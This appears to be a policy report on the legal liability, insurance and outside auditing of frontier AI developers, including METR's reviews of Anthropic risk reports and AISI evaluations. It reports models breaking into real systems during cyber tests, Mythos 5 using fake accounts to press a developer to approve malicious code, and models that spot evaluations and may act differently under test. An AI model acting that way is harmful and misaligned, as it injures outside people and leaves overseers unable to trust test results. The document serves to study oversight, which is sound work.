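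Federal law lets the FTC act against deceptive practices and against unfair ones, meaning practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Like California's law, this covers a false claim about safety even if no AI statute required the company to make that claim. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. It must first obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach. Facebook, for example, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A first FTC case against an AI developer is therefore more likely to produce commitments than a large fine, though those commitments would be much easier to enforce than a framework the developer can rewrite whenever it likes.

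### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The practices they consider unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had filed a response by November 13.

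The nonprofits cannot issue investigative subpoenas, so they get around the knowledge gap by relying on reported incidents and on public warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk. However, a chief executive's belief that AI could destroy civilization does not show that a particular training run is likely to do so. If lawsuits regularly relied on such warnings, executives would also have a reason to stop giving them.

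Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The Unfair Competition Law has required this of private plaintiffs since 2004. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet the requirement if it had to divert staff time and other resources to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may qualify. Persuading a judge to halt the work of five companies will probably be harder, especially while Congress is considering rules for the same technology.

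### A settlement over a teenager's death

People who say a chatbot injured them or a relative have filed dozens of suits. One of the most closely watched concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

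In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Treating the app as a product matters because, as TNW's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* points out, product liability law developed around physical goods. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms.

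The case therefore opened a way to sue but did not settle causation, because at that stage Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true. At trial, Garcia would have had to persuade a jury that a safer design would probably have prevented her son's death, while the defendants could have pointed to other troubles in his life. She had unusually good evidence, since his conversations showed what the chatbot had written and when, but they could not show what would have happened without it.

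Other victims will often have less evidence. If a criminal empties someone's bank account, that person may not know the criminal used an AI model, let alone which one. Sometimes only the developer has the evidence. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a plaintiff asked a court to make OpenAI preserve and hand over another user's complete chat logs.

Plaintiffs often plead several legal theories because they cannot be sure which one a court will accept. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges a defective design and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and also a violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Even under strict liability, the plaintiff must prove that the defect caused the injury. State consumer-protection suits largely avoid the need for this proof, since the penalty depends on the deception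 and not on any particular injury.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union addresses missing evidence more directly. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

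The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to establish when the company controls the evidence:

1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form.
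3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the company does comply but the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it is presuming is likely.
5. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Suppose a doctor in Lyon uses a diagnostic program built on Larkfield's model, and the program misses a patient's infection. The patient does not have to explain how the model works. If Larkfield refuses a court order to disclose its medical tests, it must prove that the product was safe. The patient must still prove that the missed diagnosis caused lasting harm, though the court can presume this if a missed infection typically causes that kind of harm.

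The directive also weakens the incentive to avoid testing. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defense. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so Larkfield could not rely on its own ignorance if an existing test would have found the problem.

A company might still prefer to withhold evidence. Suppose the patient is claiming €200,000, and Larkfield has a memo in which it admits that the model often misses infections. If disclosing the memo would encourage 1,000 similar patients to sue, Larkfield could face €200 million in claims, compared with a loss of €200,000 if it keeps the memo secret. A presumption that applies only to one case can be too weak to make companies disclose their most damaging documents, so courts would also need the power to fine companies that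 withhold them. Whether courts have that power depends on national procedure.

Another presumption applies when a product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A violation of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would probably qualify, but those requirements have been delayed until at least December 2027. Until then, claimants have fewer specific rules to cite.

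Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it. The directive takes effect only through national laws, which member states have until December 9 to adopt. If a country misses that deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

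The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk systems and presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system to produce a harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Businesses harmed by AI, and people who suffer discrimination without physical injury, must therefore rely on national fault rules that differ from country to country.

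### Insurance and large losses

Insurance could cover part of the harm that a developer cannot pay for, but many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

One faulty model can injure many customers at once, which makes the harm difficult to insure. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million AI claim. If their accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, with little variation from year to year. If they all use the same model and any failure affects every hospital at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years but owes $10 billion about once in a hundred years. The average cost is the same, but collecting $120 million a year in premiums would keep the insurer solvent only in the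 first case.

Some specialist insurers do sell AI cover. In 2025 the insurance firm Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began covering losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This cover can help a business whose chatbot gives customers bad answers, but it was not designed for a catastrophe.

Governments have dealt with such risks by making insurance compulsory. American law requires the operator of a large nuclear reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier developers would give each one a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. An official can easily check whether a developer has bought insurance, but deciding how much it needs is much harder. If the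 law also capped liability, as it does for nuclear power, victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap.

### Waiting for harm and waiting for a judgment

Critics object that liability works only after someone is hurt, which would be unacceptable for a catastrophe. This is a strong objection to relying on damages alone, but a weaker one to suits like California's, because the state can ask for an injunction before anyone dies and can win under the Unfair Competition Law without proving an injury. Even so, it took a smaller harm, the attack on Hugging Face, to alert the state.

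Courts are also slow. Santa Clara County filed the California lead paint case in 2000. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion in 2014, an appeals court reduced the companies' responsibility in 2017, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI released three major models between June and September 2026, so a case that lasted even three years would end long after the company had replaced the models in dispute.

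A court can grant a preliminary injunction, which restrains a company while the case continues, in weeks instead of years. The judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. When a government sues under a California law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the company, unless the company shows it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

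To show that it will probably win, the state needs evidence before discovery has produced much. A statute that required developers to provide incident reports and preserved logs before any lawsuit began would help.

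## What outside reviewers of AI developers could verify

Outside reviewers can examine a developer's evidence before anyone is hurt or goes to court. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, has published several such reviews of Anthropic. Most respond to a risk report, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### What a reviewer may be given

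Anyone can read a developer's public documents, which is how the Midas Project compared OpenAI's promises with its safety reports. A reviewer with access to the model can also test it. Internal records show whether the company did what it says it did, and interviews help a reviewer learn which records to ask for.

Anthropic has given METR different combinations of these. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it showed the reviewers five passages it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model.

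It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR concluded that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing more hard tasks. A few weeks of testing therefore can't give a regulator proof that a model is unable to carry out a cyberattack.

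A request for records can uncover problems that the developer missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

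No outside team could repeat that search by hand. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to review them. A person reading one transcript per minute would need about 77 working years. A reviewer could instead read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared, like the backchecks in Gujarat, but the sample would have to be large to catch something as rare as four incidents.

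### Four levels of assurance

Because reviews differ so much in depth, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Some contributors work for organizations, including METR, that carry out such reviews, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The auditor might find that the new model from Larkfield, the invented developer, can carry out a cyberattack, but would probably never see the engineer's memo about the previous model.

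AAL-2 gives the auditor more internal information, depends less on the company's statements and covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The auditor could ask for staff messages about earlier tests and might find the memo. But if Larkfield's own employees did the search, they could leave the memo out.

At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less on trust and might search Larkfield's servers directly. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter, such as a second set of computing logs. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet. Even AAL-4 would not reveal a danger that Larkfield doesn't know about and no existing test can detect.

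AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. For now, a law can require an audit that makes lying harder, but not one that rules it out. Penalties for misleading the auditor and protection for employees who expose a lie have to address the lies that audits miss.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Under a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, a developer that releases four models a year could be selling a model the auditor has never seen.

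### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. One section covers the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, in settings where the consequences could be severe. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

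Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment the company knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely to affect a model's behavior in every situation. The company accepts that such misalignment might appear only in some situations, but expects its safeguards to prevent most of the resulting harm.

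Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering their conclusions.

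The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt greatly reduces how much a favorable verdict should reassure a regulator. Suppose the regulator starts out 80 percent sure that the risk is low. If the company's method reports low risk 90 percent of the time when the risk is low, but also 60 percent of the time when it is high, a report of low risk should raise the regulator's confidence only to about 86 percent. If the method wrongly reported low risk only 5 percent of the time when the risk was high, the same report should raise it to nearly 99 percent.

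Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring for model misbehavior was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed with the overall rating, but an official who had only the public version would have put too much trust in one of the main safeguards. The Illinois bill creates the same problem by sending the state a redacted audit report.

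A model's limited ability is also a temporary reason for confidence. If the next model is much more capable, Anthropic will have to rely more on the safeguards and training that the reviewers found less convincing. The October review therefore doesn't carry over to later models, even if the company's procedures stay the same.

In other reviews too, METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disputed the argument for it. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk of models automating research and development as very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but later tests persuaded it that the model wasn't capable enough.

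METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but this time METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a law required auditors to report only whether a developer passed or failed, all three reviews might be passes, and officials would not see the findings that could help them prepare for the next model.

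### More access and more redaction

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

The company can still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

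| METR's work | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days of model access | Could edit the summary |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Could redact private information, and removed most of the best evidence |

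Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing a company's research methods could speed up the race that worries safety researchers. But nobody outside the two organizations can tell whether METR interpreted the evidence well, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

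Brundage and colleagues suggest giving some regulators the unredacted version and the public a summary. This would solve part of the problem, but only if the agency could keep the full version secret and had someone who could read it critically.

### A government with its own evaluators

Britain has such people in its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the government's science and technology department. It was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It doesn't need fees from developers, but it does need their cooperation to test models before release.

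One of AISI's evaluations in 2026 measured how well AI agents, including some built on Claude Mythos 5, could carry out cyberattacks. AISI gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people and systems outside the test. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

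AISI published an incident report in August and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 the institute had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It then resumed most of its testing. Even an expert government team can therefore cause the kind of harm it is trying to measure, and a smaller agency that copied its tests without its security staff would take a greater risk.

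AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the better behavior came from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested. A government without its own evaluators would have had little basis for questioning the developer's explanation. AISI's expertise allowed it to question that explanation but did not settle which one was right.

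### Models that suspect a test

AI models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this possibility does not necessarily believe it or behave differently. But if it does behave differently, its test results no longer describe how it will act for customers.

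Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5 percent of the cases it does not identify as tests, and never in a case it identifies as a test. If it identifies 960 of 1,000 test cases as tests, only the other 40 can reveal the problem, and about two will. The measured failure rate would be about 0.2 percent. The model would pass under a law that allows a 1 percent failure rate, although its failure rate among customers could be close to 5 percent.

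Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved well only during tests, and regulators could punish the company for that. An AI model may also act differently under test, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk report, but its developer may not know whether it does. In that case, the developer would not have gamed the rule, so regulators could not prove that it had.

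More tests of the same kind would not help, since they would share the same error. Officials would also need records of ordinary use, and would have to treat a clean test result as weaker evidence than it looks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

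### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments rely on private regulators instead of trying to match the developers' expertise. They call the arrangement a regulatory market. It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private organizations apply for licenses to regulate, each with its own rules and methods.
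3. Every developer must buy regulation from a licensed organization, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks whether the companies under each private regulator achieve the required outcomes, and suspends or revokes the license of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Unlike an auditor, a private regulator writes detailed rules and can enforce them. It can also pay higher salaries than a ministry and invest in better ways of testing models. Competition gives it a reason to find rules that cost developers less for the same level of safety. The government still needs experts, but they judge a few private regulators by results instead of inspecting every model.

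Competition could also reward leniency, as it did when bond issuers began paying rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient regulator would lose its license. This threat is credible when harms are frequent and measurable. If self-driving cars under one regulator crash twice as often as those under the others, officials will notice within months.

Judging a regulator by its record works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a lenient regulator has five clients, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. There is about a 60 percent chance that none of them will cause one in ten years, leaving the regulator with a perfect record. The government could instead judge the regulator by smaller incidents, such as models reaching systems they were not supposed to enter, but only if developers had to report them.

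### SB 813 and AB 1405

California adopted a limited form of this idea in 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. In an early version, the Attorney General would have designated private organizations to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would have certified models against its own plan for reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, subject to the Attorney General's approval of the plan. Certification would have been voluntary and presumably at the developer's expense. If someone sued over an injury, certification would have helped the developer show that it had taken reasonable care.

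Under AB 1405, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, anyone performing an AI audit required by state law would have to enroll with the Government Operations Agency and pay a fee. The public could report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The bill did not require any company to undergo an audit or set a technical standard for audits, and it left companies to choose and pay their auditors.

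The legislature amended both proposals before they became law, so the final terms may differ from these. The early texts used auditors in two different ways. SB 813 relied on a reward, which attracts developers that expect to pass and fear lawsuits, but a developer with a dangerous model or few assets could choose not to take part. AB 1405 relied on other laws to create demand for audits, and SB 53 doesn't require audits.

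A registry of auditors costs little and could still be useful. If auditors also had to file their results, an official could notice one that had never failed a client and examine its work first. Researchers found such an auditor of hiring software in New York. Illinois made audits mandatory, but neither California bill did.

### Fees, access and too few experts

The most common objection to private auditors is that they depend on the companies they examine. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges (2026) considers valuable payment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors who work inside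 banks, but banks don't have the power to remove those supervisors.

METR's published criticisms suggest that depending on developers for access has not led it to merely endorse them, but they don't show what it might have said if access had been guaranteed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. A central fund like Gujarat's would remove the dependence on fees, and a legal right of access would prevent a developer from shutting out a critic.

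There are also too few experts. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside the companies. Permanently placing a team of six in each company would take 24 people, about two thirds of METR's staff. Accreditation and joint teams could help other organizations enter the field, as Brundage and colleagues propose, but training people takes time, and a law that demanded hundreds of audits at once would probably lead to shallow ones.

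### What auditors can check without an agreed standard

Adding more auditors would not by itself make the results comparable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that much of the discussion about auditing AI companies is premature. Companies rarely make standardized claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute, she writes, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

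Cotra still thinks outside reviewers are valuable, but wants the evidence about risk to be open, so that researchers can develop standards instead of relying on the private judgment of a few people. This conflicts with the redactions that companies demand. Reviewers could partly resolve this by publishing their methods and reasoning in full, even where they have to leave out the company's data.

An auditor can still check simpler facts, such as whether Larkfield's cyberattack test used the model the company later released, whether staff recorded every result, and whether managers received the engineer's memo. None of these checks would show that the model is safe, but each would give officials a definite answer they could base a penalty on.

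The lack of a standard becomes more dangerous if an audit protects a company in court. Larkfield would buy its $30 million precaution if it could pay for an accident in full and was certain to be held liable. But the precaution would no longer be worth $30 million to Larkfield if a cheap audit certificate halved its chance of losing in court. The audit would then make the public less safe, unless the auditor insisted on the precaution.

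A legislature could avoid this by limiting the protection to the risks the auditor examined and withdrawing it if the developer misled the auditor. It could also deny protection for audits at AAL-1, which rely heavily on the company's own information. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Such a body could repeat a random sample of audits and revoke the accreditation of firms that did poor work. The state would then need experts in one place instead of in every agency.
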